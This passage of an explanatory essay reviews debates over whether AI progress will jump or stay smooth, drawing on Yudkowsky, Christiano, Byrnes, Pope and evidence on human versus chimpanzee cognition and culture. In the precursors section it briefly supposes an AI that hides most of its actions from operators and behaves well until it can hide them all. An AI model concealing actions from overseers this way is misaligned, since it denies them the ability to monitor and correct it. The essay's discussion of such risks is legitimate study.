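The human case shows that one brain design can master fields it never evolved for. It is weaker evidence that the change behind this ability was small, since our lineage had six or seven million years to accumulate changes. People needed no further genetic changes to take up farming, metalworking, writing and chemistry, but they did so one after another over about 11,000 years. This history is better evidence that the brain is general than that generality produces results suddenly.

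A week later, Yudkowsky discussed what the addition was with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Cotra asked what would change if the step from chimpanzee to human had been mostly a matter of brain size. Yudkowsky answered that this would be "a pretty different world", in which intelligence was more predictable and less dangerous. He doubted that size explained the step. Extra brain tissue uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy, so if size were enough, large animals such as dinosaurs and elephants should have become intelligent first. He concluded that hominins must have had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth the energy they used.

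Christiano thought the difference was mostly the number of neurons. He pointed out that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared, and that chimpanzees are already extremely clever for animals. Whatever made larger brains worthwhile was therefore probably in place before our lineage split from theirs. (Elephants are also a poor test of size, because nearly all their neurons are in the cerebellum.)

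Cotra then pointed out that the dinosaurs are evidence of better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not of a major improvement between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require the later improvement in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry while hominin brains were growing. This matters for the analogy because if apes already had most of the algorithm, the last step was closer to scaling up a known design, and AI developers can see that kind of progress coming.

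### Precursors with little impact

Christiano had argued that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can have 95% of the technology but less than 10% of the impact. An AI built on 19 of 20 crucial ideas may be nearly useless at a task that needs all 20. The environment can also have thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave until it can hide all of them. In his model of self-improvement, a design just short of runaway growth also does far less than one just past it.

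Yudkowsky asks for an example of an earlier online shop that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and grew to a tenth of Amazon's size, or of chimpanzees whose spaceships get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Four of his other examples are easier to check.

| Example | What came before | First success | First large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | Gliders and small unmanned aircraft | 1903: flew for up to 59 seconds | Military use in the First World War, 11 years later |
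| Chicago nuclear pile | Piles that couldn't sustain a chain reaction | 1942: produced half a watt | Atomic bombs, under three years later |
| Bitcoin | Proposals for similar currencies that nobody put into use | 2009: coins worth almost nothing | Total value of $1 billion, four years later |
| AlphaGo | Go programs as good as strong amateurs | 2015: beat a professional player | Beat one of the world's best players, five months later |

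Yudkowsky is mostly right about the precursors. No glider carried passengers across a country, and the proposals that preceded Bitcoin processed no payments. But in the first three cases, the first version that worked was also nearly useless, and its large effects came only after years of improvement. Christiano made this point about the Flyer in a discussion with colleagues. He said people had to make aeroplanes much better before they mattered, and he thought this was also why so few people had been working on them. If AI follows the same pattern, the first system with all the crucial ideas will work poorly, and others will have time to copy it.

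Yudkowsky can reasonably answer that the interval could be much shorter for AI. A company with a working AI can run it on a hundred times as many chips, whereas the Wrights couldn't make their aeroplane a hundred times as powerful by adding more engines. The examples therefore support his claim that precursors can be useless, but they don't show how long the first successful version would stay weak.

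AlphaGo is Yudkowsky's best case, because its results came so quickly. Christiano estimated how far ahead of the trend it was. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo's successor of 2017 was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. Programs had previously gained around 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra computing power and for ratings that probably exaggerated the gain, he settled on about ten years, up from his initial estimate of five or six. AI Impacts' study of technological trends counted only jumps of at least ten years.

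Christiano still didn't think this was much evidence about powerful AI. Individuals or small groups had written most earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory put far more people and computers into the problem. He expects large jumps in areas where people have spent little money before, but he thinks companies will already have spent enormous sums on the most important kinds of AI by the time those systems become dangerous.

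### The charge that smoothness is an unargued default

Yudkowsky calls Christiano's essay a "filibuster" for smooth progress. He says Christiano treats smoothness as what everyone should expect, finds a possible flaw in each argument for a jump, and then returns to smoothness as though he had proved it. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an essay that instead assumes a fast takeoff and shows that each argument for a slow one might fail.

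Yudkowsky also objects that smoothness is a specific claim about how technology turns into ability and ability into impact. Christiano says the human leap happened because evolution had a different target, but he doesn't derive the curve that should result when the target changes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had at least tried to use the hominin record to constrain the shape of such a curve. Yudkowsky concedes that this may be an unfair demand for rigour.

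The criticism of the essay is fair, since it gave little evidence for its starting point, but it applies less well to the wider case for smooth progress. By 2021, AI Impacts had found that large, clear jumps were uncommon. Christiano told Yudkowsky that people had examined every example they could find, and almost none looked like what Yudkowsky was predicting for AI. Yudkowsky could reply that a general mind differs from ships and bridges, but then the main evidence for a jump is again the single case of humans.

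Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test, because he expected the decisive events to come very late and was prepared for either slow or fast progress before then, including in coding tools. Christiano complained that anyone so undecided should be surprised each time progress was steady, and shouldn't claim credit when it jumped.

### Whether well-funded developers could miss a core

Christiano expects individual AI projects to make sudden gains all the time. A team might discover a standard training trick it had missed, and its system would suddenly start to work. He told Yudkowsky that the best systems rarely improve this way, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. The one exception he allowed is a new competitor that improves faster than the leaders and overtakes them. The size of the jump then depends on whether the newcomer releases a system while it is still slightly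 worse than the leaders' or waits until it is far better.

He applies the same reasoning to an AI that takes off by improving itself. If one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. When Christiano and colleagues returned to this, he guessed that the time an AI would need to take off might halve every year. At that rate, an AI able to take off in two years would appear about 13 years before one able to do it in two hours, so the slower system would have time to finish before the faster one appeared.

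Yudkowsky didn't believe that the AI systems of 2021 were anywhere on this curve. He thought GPT-3 would never take off, even with a billion times longer to think. Cotra suggested that he and Christiano really disagreed about how the time needed for takeoff would change as AI got stronger. Both thought it was infinite for a weak enough AI and finite for a strong enough one. Yudkowsky expected it to fall from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to be very long when it first became finite and then to shrink year by year.

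Yudkowsky thinks one small change can open many domains because he believes in a core of generality, a compact set of mechanisms that, once complete, lets a mind learn almost anything. In his view, an AI with only shallow substitutes for the core could be useful in many areas and still be unable to redesign itself. Christiano called this model "bonkers". He expects generality to come from many improvements, each of which helps somewhat even without the others.

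The two also disagree about investors. Yudkowsky borrows the venture capitalist Peter Thiel's idea that innovators rely on secrets, meaning truths that someone could discover but few people believe. If the route to general AI is such a secret, one group could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, even if the industry spends a trillion on AI overall. Christiano's view requires many rich companies to know roughly where the valuable route is and already be following it.

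Yudkowsky compared this faith in foresight with the stock market. In September 2021, shares linked to the Chinese property company Evergrande were falling sharply, although he had been reading about its troubles for weeks. If prices can react late in a market full of professional investors, he argued, AI companies can certainly overlook something. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone has perfect foresight. But a price can fall in a day because selling is easy, while building a powerful AI takes longer and gives competitors more time to notice and follow.

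### Byrnes's undiscovered brain-like algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most detailed recent version of the idea of a core. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's explosive rise to superintelligence.) Steven Byrnes is a physicist who now studies AI safety at the Astera Institute. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent and that the danger comes from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has discovered.

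Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all run much the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building it fit in our genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same unmodified design. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do what the cortex does. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple algorithm exists and is still unknown.

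Byrnes expects this algorithm to need very little hardware. He guesses that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing used to train the leading language model of 2022. Once the approach was doing anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take up to 30 more person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks this stage would last two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run goes from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

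Byrnes expects such a short interval because of how the new AI would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks they then struggle to go far beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from experience, like AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game. He argues that for such a system, nearly all the difficulty is in reaching human-level understanding, and continuing past it is easy. Unlike Yudkowsky's account, this one doesn't require the AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks the critical jump will already have happened by the time the AI is good enough at AI research to do that.

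Yudkowsky answers the objection that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now by arguing that good ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. Suitcases, for example, went without wheels for decades. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize, and notes that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated. Someone replying to his post suggests that cost could also explain the delay. The reply includes an estimate that a human lifetime of thought takes very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Researchers may only now be able to afford many experiments on that scale.

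### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied beneath Byrnes's post that the first version of the new algorithm would be weak and inefficient, so it would first become useful on a huge cluster of chips. He expects such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with language models, so its early benefits would be a continuation of existing progress.

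Greenblatt also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, but making them this good took years of research. Go isn't a clear precedent for an instant jump either. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players took 30 to 300 times as much computing, and Go programs had spent years in the human range before AlphaGo.

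Another reader argued against Byrnes that natural selection can build a brain only from changes that each help at the time, so the human algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts. If there are 20 of them, an AI with seven should already be somewhat better than an AI with six. Someone replied that engineers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. Steam engines developed from simpler engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place.

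Byrnes's own answer was that partial versions might exist without attracting attention. Language models have raised the standard for what counts as impressive, so a new algorithm could improve for years and still look worse than products people already use. Competitors who copy existing successes would see it as a dead end until it suddenly succeeded.

It is also the best available explanation of how a rich industry could overlook a core, since investors tend to fund whatever already works. But it assumes that developers couldn't improve language models by adding the half-finished algorithm to them. Byrnes thinks imitation would only hold such an algorithm back, while Greenblatt expects the combination to work better than either alone.

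Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's extreme scenario at about 3%. In it, a small team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave around a 10% chance that a less extreme jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, would happen before AI could fully automate AI research. He also counted the huge investment in AI as modest evidence for the gradual view, which had predicted it.

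### What would count as evidence for a core

In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that language models didn't yet generalize much beyond the areas covered by their data. He allowed that something between them and humans in generality might exist, but said nobody had seen it. Language models have since become that intermediate. They write software, work through long tasks as agents and help with research mathematics. They got there through a series of models, each of them useful. This is evidence against the idea that an AI must have the whole core before it can be broadly useful, but weaker evidence against a core that makes learning deeper or more efficient, because people still learn from far less data than models do.

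Byrnes has adjusted his position accordingly. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He admitted that he would have underestimated them if forced to guess earlier. He still expects them to struggle more the further a task is from their training data. His interviewer objected that people can always decide afterwards that a task wasn't novel, which makes the claim hard to test. In his 2025 post, Byrnes set a different test, in which an AI must found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. If language models pass it after a series of ordinary improvements, few gaps in their abilities will remain for his missing algorithm to explain.

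Yudkowsky proposed a test of his own to Christiano and colleagues. If systems like GPT stopped improving until someone found a new architecture, he would take that as a sign that humans differ from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees in kind as well as in size. Christiano thought this test was too easy to meet, because developers change their designs constantly, and that the size of the gain would be more informative. A new method that cut the cost of training threefold would fit his view. Strong evidence for a core would be a method that beat language models at many unrelated tasks, using a thousandth of the computing and little training on any of them.

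Existing benchmarks might not give much warning of such a method. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether graphs of performance against model size should look unusual as AI approached the core. Yudkowsky replied that they might not, because the decisive technology could perform unremarkably on familiar tasks at first and improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

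## Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both attribute human power to an algorithm that each person's brain runs. Many anthropologists attribute most of it to shared know-how that each generation inherits and adds to. Stout and Hecht (2017) sort the theories into two groups. On "individual cognition" accounts, humans evolved greater intelligence, which let them invent more and master harder ideas. On "cultural evolution" accounts, the difference comes from uniquely human psychological traits that let culture accumulate. The distinction affects the argument about AI because a better brain design could bring new abilities at once, whereas a stock of knowledge takes many people a long time to build.

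### Henrich's feedback loop

The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), argues that without inherited knowledge, people aren't clever enough to survive in most of the places they live. Some of his evidence comes from lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. They couldn't hunt or fish well enough to feed themselves, so they lived on fish from the local Yandruwandha people and on nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha made into flour. The explorers copied only part of the local method for preparing nardoo, which destroys vitamin B1 in the body if prepared badly. Burke and Wills died. King joined the Yandruwandha and survived until a search party found him.

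The story shows that a human brain and a European education can't replace local know-how, at least when there are only weeks to acquire it. It is still consistent with individual humans being cleverer than apes, because a chimpanzee would have died at Cooper Creek too, and chimpanzees in their own forests also rely on what they learned from their mothers.

Henrich explains human success as a feedback loop. Once a group knows how to cook, track animals and remove poisons from plants, its members gain a lot by learning well. Natural selection then favours bigger brains and closer attention to skilled people. Those brains preserve and extend the group's know-how, which makes learning even more valuable. On this account, much of our individual intelligence results from culture. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to the general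 view that humans dominate other animals through the products of culture rather than the "smartness" of individuals.

Henrich argues that most clever species never entered the loop, despite its rewards, because it is hard to start. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that has to work everything out alone soon reaches the point where a bigger brain uses more energy than it helps the animal gain. Bigger brains are worth having only when there is plenty of know-how to absorb, but a group can't build up much know-how without bigger brains. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, including Henrich, found in the simulation described earlier that species that learn mostly alone face a fitness valley. They conclude that only a narrow evolutionary path leads to a self-reinforcing rise like ours.

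Henrich suggests that hominins took this path after they came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had dropped. Predators forced them into larger groups, where they had more individuals to learn from. In a large group, some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival. Because these pairs lasted, more relatives knew one another and could help feed a slow-growing, large-brained child.

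Henrich calls this story speculative, and baboons count against it, since they also live on the ground in large groups surrounded by predators but have almost no technology. Perhaps only an ape that already made tools could have taken this path. *The origins of human cumulative culture* puts more weight on food, and proposes that early hominins changed how they foraged and lived together. On either account, the start of cumulative culture would have depended on several circumstances coinciding, which would help explain why it happened only once.

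### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans mainly evolved greater general intelligence, young children should beat apes about equally at every kind of problem. If humans mainly evolved skills for learning from others, children should be ahead on social problems first. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia and were used to people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it and using a rattling sound to work out which container held a reward. Social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying the solution to a puzzle.

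| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, average** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, average** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

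Children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tests, but children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of human thinking.

The pattern is striking, but it depends heavily on a few trials. About two-thirds of the social gap comes from learning from a demonstration, which each participant attempted only three times. Without that task, children still lead chimpanzees by 69% to 49%. The tie on causality depends on a single trial, in which 74% of chimpanzees but only 23% of children used a stick to reach a reward. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that children may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.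 This would be a difference in individual reasoning that happens to help most with social problems.

Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which might have put apes at a disadvantage in the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these tasks got similar results when apes interacted with other apes. They add that dogs do better than chimpanzees on similar social tasks and worse on physical ones. The dog comparison is awkward for their own hypothesis, because dogs have lived in close contact with human culture for thousands of years and have built nothing, so being good at reading people is clearly not enough to build a culture.

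Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so they had years of experience that the children lacked. But a child of two and a half already has a brain about four-fifths of adult size, nearly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the children still did no better than the chimpanzees on tests of space and quantities. Older children do pull far ahead, but by then their brains have matured and they have had years of language and teaching, so testing at a later age would make it hard to separate the two causes.

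Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* reports that people did better on virtually all simple tasks in Cantlon and Piantadosi's review. This is the opposite of the previous result, but the two are compatible if the general advantage appears only later in childhood.

### What chimpanzees can learn from one another

Some researchers have argued that apes can't copy know-how at all. On this view, chimpanzee traditions are behaviours that any chimpanzee could invent alone, and its companions only draw its attention to the right place or object. If so, chimpanzee culture could never go beyond what one chimpanzee can discover.

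In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. They gave each group a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched one of about 75 wooden balls lying nearby, pulled out a stiff drawer, held it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close. No chimpanzee solved it in three months, though each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and keepers never found a ball inside.

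The researchers then trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days and let the others watch her. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned the skill. All of them had seen it work at least nine times, and those who saw more successes tended to learn faster. Individuals varied widely. One female, Rachel, succeeded after nine observations, while another, Maggie, watched 289 and never did.

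So chimpanzees can learn from others something they apparently can't invent. The study doesn't establish whether they imitated the actions or learned only that balls and drawers go together and worked out the rest. The estimated share of the learning that was social is also very uncertain, ranging from 18.5% of cases to all of them. In *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen told Utrecht University that this was "only one study" and that humans are far more inclined to learn socially. People readily copy actions that seem to have no purpose, which chimpanzees mostly don't do.

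The experiment also needed humans to provide the invention. In the wild, a chimpanzee has to invent the skill, and the skill then has to spread before it dies out. The second 2024 study, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues' *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, looked for signs that this has happened. Chimpanzees' stick and stem tools rot, so the study used genes as a record of past contact, comparing genetic links between 35 sites across Africa with the feeding techniques chimpanzees use at each one.

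Chimpanzees' most elaborate techniques use several tools in sequence. In the Congo region, for example, they dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick and then fish out the insects with a stem chewed into a brush. According to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, these toolsets had the strongest links across populations that are now far apart. Simple techniques, which chimpanzees can easily reinvent, should show no such pattern. Females move to new groups when they mature, and they probably carried the techniques with them. Where one site has a full toolset and another has simpler versions, the genetic evidence suggests past migration between the two, as one would expect if chimpanzees had built the complex version from the simple one.

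This evidence is indirect, since nobody has watched a chimpanzee technique improve over generations. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* raises the same problem with earlier fieldwork, where researchers also had to infer a technique's history. Chimpanzee culture has also accumulated little. *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no sign of build-up beyond tools with three parts.

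Even so, both studies make an all-or-nothing difference between humans and apes less likely. If chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture, the last common ancestor may have had some too. Gunasekaram and colleagues think chimpanzee culture stayed at an early stage because groups had too little contact. In their view, members of the genus *Homo* began to move between groups more and came to depend permanently on what they learned from one another.

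### The Tasmanian model

If contact matters that much, human technology should also depend on how many people can learn from one another. In 2004 Henrich proposed that Aboriginal Tasmanians had such simple tools because too few people could do so. Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they used about two dozen kinds of tools. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but evidence of both disappears from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago.

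In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. Results vary, though, and β measures how widely. Now and then a learner does better than the person they copied, by luck or insight, and a larger population has more chances of producing such a learner. The skill of the best person changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

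where N is the number of learners. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many people try. With β set at 1, an easier skill with an α of 8 and a harder one with an α of 9 change as follows.

| Learners | Easier skill, change per generation | Harder skill, change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 16,000 | +2.3 | +1.3 |

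The easier skill needs about 1,700 people to sustain it, and the harder one about 4,600. People on an island of 4,000 therefore keep improving at the first and slowly lose the second, even though their brains don't change. As in Lewis and Laland's simulation, a population just past the threshold improves only very slowly.

Critics doubt both the model and its application to Tasmania. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the result depends on everyone copying the best person available. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, which makes population size matter much less. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that hunter-gatherers' tools reflect their environment and way of life, so Tasmanians may simply have had the tools they needed. Giving up fish may also have been a sensible choice on a coast with plenty of seals and shellfish.

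Evidence from other islands gives the idea some support. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of fishing and shellfishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 types, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. But Yap had 43 types with under 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000, so population seems to be one influence among several. The Tasmanian case remains too disputed to show that having too few people can cause a society to lose technology, though neither side attributes the Tasmanians' tools to their individual intelligence.

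### Evidence for a difference between individuals

The strongest opposition to the cultural account comes from psychologists who think the human mind can do something an ape's cannot, whatever culture surrounds it. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that only humans reason well about relations between relations. In a typical test, the participant sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Neither pair contains any of the original shapes, so the participant has to match the relation of sameness. Penn and colleagues think apes' weakness at this kind of reasoning affects nearly every area of their thinking and goes deeper than language or culture can explain.

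Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported in 1997 that chimpanzees could pass that test if they had previously learned to use one plastic token for "same" and another for "different". Penn and colleagues argue that an animal can achieve such results without any idea of a relation, by matching the amount of variety in each pair, since an identical pair has none and a different pair has some. But if the chimpanzees did understand sameness, symbols that people gave them had improved what they could do by themselves.

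Apes raised among people offer a broader test, because they receive some human culture without having a human brain. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate by pointing at symbols, was the most successful. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many for odd things he had never done. He carried out about 72% correctly, and a two-year-old girl carried out about 66%. But children soon speak in long sentences, while Kanzi rarely combined more than two or three symbols. No ape raised among people has mastered anything like reading or arithmetic at the level of an ordinary ten-year-old, so some of the difference must be biological. The biological difference might be better reasoning, better memory, or a stronger drive to learn from others, and Kanzi's results aren't enough to determine which.

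Deaf children in Nicaragua come close to the reverse case. When new schools brought many of them together from the late 1970s, they had no shared language, and their teachers didn't sign. Within years, the children had created a sign language. No group of apes has done anything similar, which suggests that human children contribute a great deal to culture as well as learning a great deal from it. But younger children who joined later learned the early version and made its grammar richer, so even this language took more than one generation of learners to develop.

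### Barnett's question about AI

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, brought this dispute into the debate about AI takeoff in a 2019 post, *Might humans not be the most intelligent animals?* He distinguished between the ability to work things out from scratch and the ability to absorb accumulated culture and build on it. If humans dominate because they are better at working things out from scratch, some key change to the brain may have evolved by chance, and AI capabilities might jump when developers find an equivalent. He thought the case for a jump was weaker if humans dominate because they can absorb and build on culture, since language models could already absorb some culture in 2019.

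The title follows from the second possibility. If culture explains our dominance, there is no reason to expect humans to also be the best at raw innovation, and some other species might be better. Barnett noted that humans don't have the most neurons, even in the forebrain. He also mentioned chimpanzees' working memory, but corrected the post after a reader pointed out that the study he had linked found humans ahead when both species had practised.

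Other readers criticized the distinction itself. One said that raw innovative ability could mean what people can invent alone using skills they have already learned, in which case humans are almost certainly far ahead of every other animal. It could also mean what they would invent if they had never learned from anyone, but then someone has to specify how they would have been raised instead. A child raised by bears, or a bear raised by people, is in an environment that suits the other species. Children who grew up in extreme isolation don't settle the matter either, because neglect damages a developing mind, and a fair comparison would need animals that had suffered the same deprivation.

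Learning from others and inventing also require many of the same mental abilities. Someone learning to make a bow has to understand why the string must be tight, keep several steps in mind and notice mistakes, and an inventor has to do the same. People also inherit some ways of thinking through culture, which improves their individual reasoning without any genetic change. Counting words let people track exact quantities, and writing lets them follow arguments too long to remember.

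Another objection was that a jump is still possible if the human advantage comes from culture rather than innovation. The ability to learn from culture went from giving our ancestors little benefit to making them dominant in a short time by evolutionary standards, so a small change in that ability might also have had a large effect. Barnett replied that the power came from the culture itself, which people accumulated slowly. That is right about the last 50,000 years, but it doesn't explain what first made accumulation possible, and a threshold in the brain could still have mattered there.

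### How much belongs to each

Some parts of the gap are fairly easy to attribute to either culture or biology. People have had roughly the same brains since well before farming, so nearly all the difference in power between a foraging band 20,000 years ago and a modern country is cultural. The difference between the bonobo Kanzi and a child with a similar upbringing is mostly biological. But the whole gap between wild chimpanzees and modern humans involves both, and there is probably no correct percentage to assign to each.

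Suppose, for illustration, that a species' power equals its members' individual ability multiplied by its stock of knowledge. Apes score 1 on each, so their power is 1. Humans score 3 for ability and 1,000 for knowledge, so theirs is 3,000. Raising only the apes' ability to the human level would add 2 to their power, and raising only their knowledge would add 999. Together these account for 1,001 of the 2,999 points that separate the species. The other 1,998 appear only when both change, so assigning them to brains or to culture would be arbitrary. The 999 points for culture are also a high estimate, because they assume that apes could use everything humans know.

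Individual intelligence and culture also changed each other. If Henrich is right, culture selected for brains that could learn and retain it, so some of hominins' individual ability evolved after culture began. The evidence supports a biological difference between humans and chimpanzees that appears early in life in learning from others, and probably extends to reasoning about hidden causes and relations. That difference was necessary but not sufficient for human power.

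## Whether AI could repeat the gain humans got from culture

If most human power comes from accumulated knowledge, the human leap may be a poor guide to what AI will do. Our ancestors gained enormously once they could build on what earlier generations had learned, but crossing that threshold was a one-time gain. AI systems enter a world that already has schools, libraries and the internet. Even an AI that learned from them better than people do would only speed up a process that began hundreds of thousands of years ago.

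### Joining an existing culture

In 2019, Barnett first asked whether culture or raw ingenuity explains human dominance. In 2021, he argued that a species can go for a very long time without accumulating any culture, then start to accumulate a little and soon become far more powerful, but that accumulating it slightly faster after that brings no comparable gain. Early humans also had to build their culture from nothing, separately from other animals. In his view, an AI slightly better than people at absorbing and extending knowledge would have no reason to start over on its own. It would join the human economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers can easily copy, and technology would advance faster for everyone.

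The argument relies on the AI being only slightly better. Someone replied to Barnett that a much cleverer AI could work out how to build advanced nanotechnology from known physics, without a culture of its own. A separate AI economy is also more plausible than the comparison with a professor suggests, because AIs can be copied. People living among a million AIs that think 30 times as fast might be like someone who wakes for only one day a month and soon loses track of the world. The AIs would start with human knowledge, but they might soon exchange ideas mainly with one another.

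A 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong argues that AI should benefit from culture gradually. It starts from the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they are better at learning from others. As in Henrich's feedback loop, the ability to learn and the stock of knowledge had to grow together, which made the process hard to start. Language models avoided this problem because they have always had an enormous amount of human writing to learn from. That stock will also stay roughly constant until AI adds much to it.

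This applies Christiano's argument about changing selection pressures to culture, as the trait that evolution began to reward late. The post concedes that an AI's ability to *use* all this knowledge could still jump. Another participant in the debate suspected that it would, once AI understood enough for everything on the internet to suddenly become much more useful. In that case AI would have a bigger overhang than early humans had, because they had very little culture to exploit and AI has thousands of years of it. One answer was that developers can use existing models to sort good training text from bad, so some of the benefit should arrive before any model reaches that level of understanding.

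### Pope's argument against the sharp left turn

The best-known version of the one-time-gain argument is a response to a prediction called the sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some AI would begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and would not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving for rocketry. At the same time, its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers want, would not carry over to these new situations. The sharp left turn includes both changes, but only the sudden gain in ability bears on whether takeoff is discontinuous.

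Soares noted that humans far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, even though they can't redesign their brains. He likewise wasn't describing an AI that redesigns itself. He knew some people would attribute the human advantage to the invention of culture and say that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat that gain, but he chose not to argue the point.

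Quintin Pope makes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Pope starts from the observation that animals learn quickly throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when their generation dies. They pass on their genes, which natural selection changes very slowly.

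Culture removed this bottleneck by letting people pass on part of what they knew. In Pope's rough calculation, a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so one person makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the permanent stock of culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly all along, and this began to matter much more once their learning could accumulate, so the leap didn't require a sudden improvement in brains.

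AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. To copy evolution, they would have to train a model from scratch through billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. In practice they use most of their computing power on one large training run. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design and training as it did on the final run. If he is right, adding all of that computing power to the final run would have at most doubled its size.

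Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope thinks little is lost because each one uses much more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 11% as much as the newest. Pope concludes that AI research has no hidden reserve, a billion times larger than what it already uses, that somebody could suddenly release, and that the human leap isn't evidence that AI will leap because its cause doesn't apply to AI.

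The figure of 100,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because a brain update and a generation of natural selection aren't comparable units and the fraction of learning that survives is a guess. Perreault compared measured changes in artefacts and bodies, and found that artefacts changed about seven times as much over 1,000 years. The measurements cover sizes and shapes rather than knowledge, so they don't refute Pope, but they show how much the answer depends on what someone counts.

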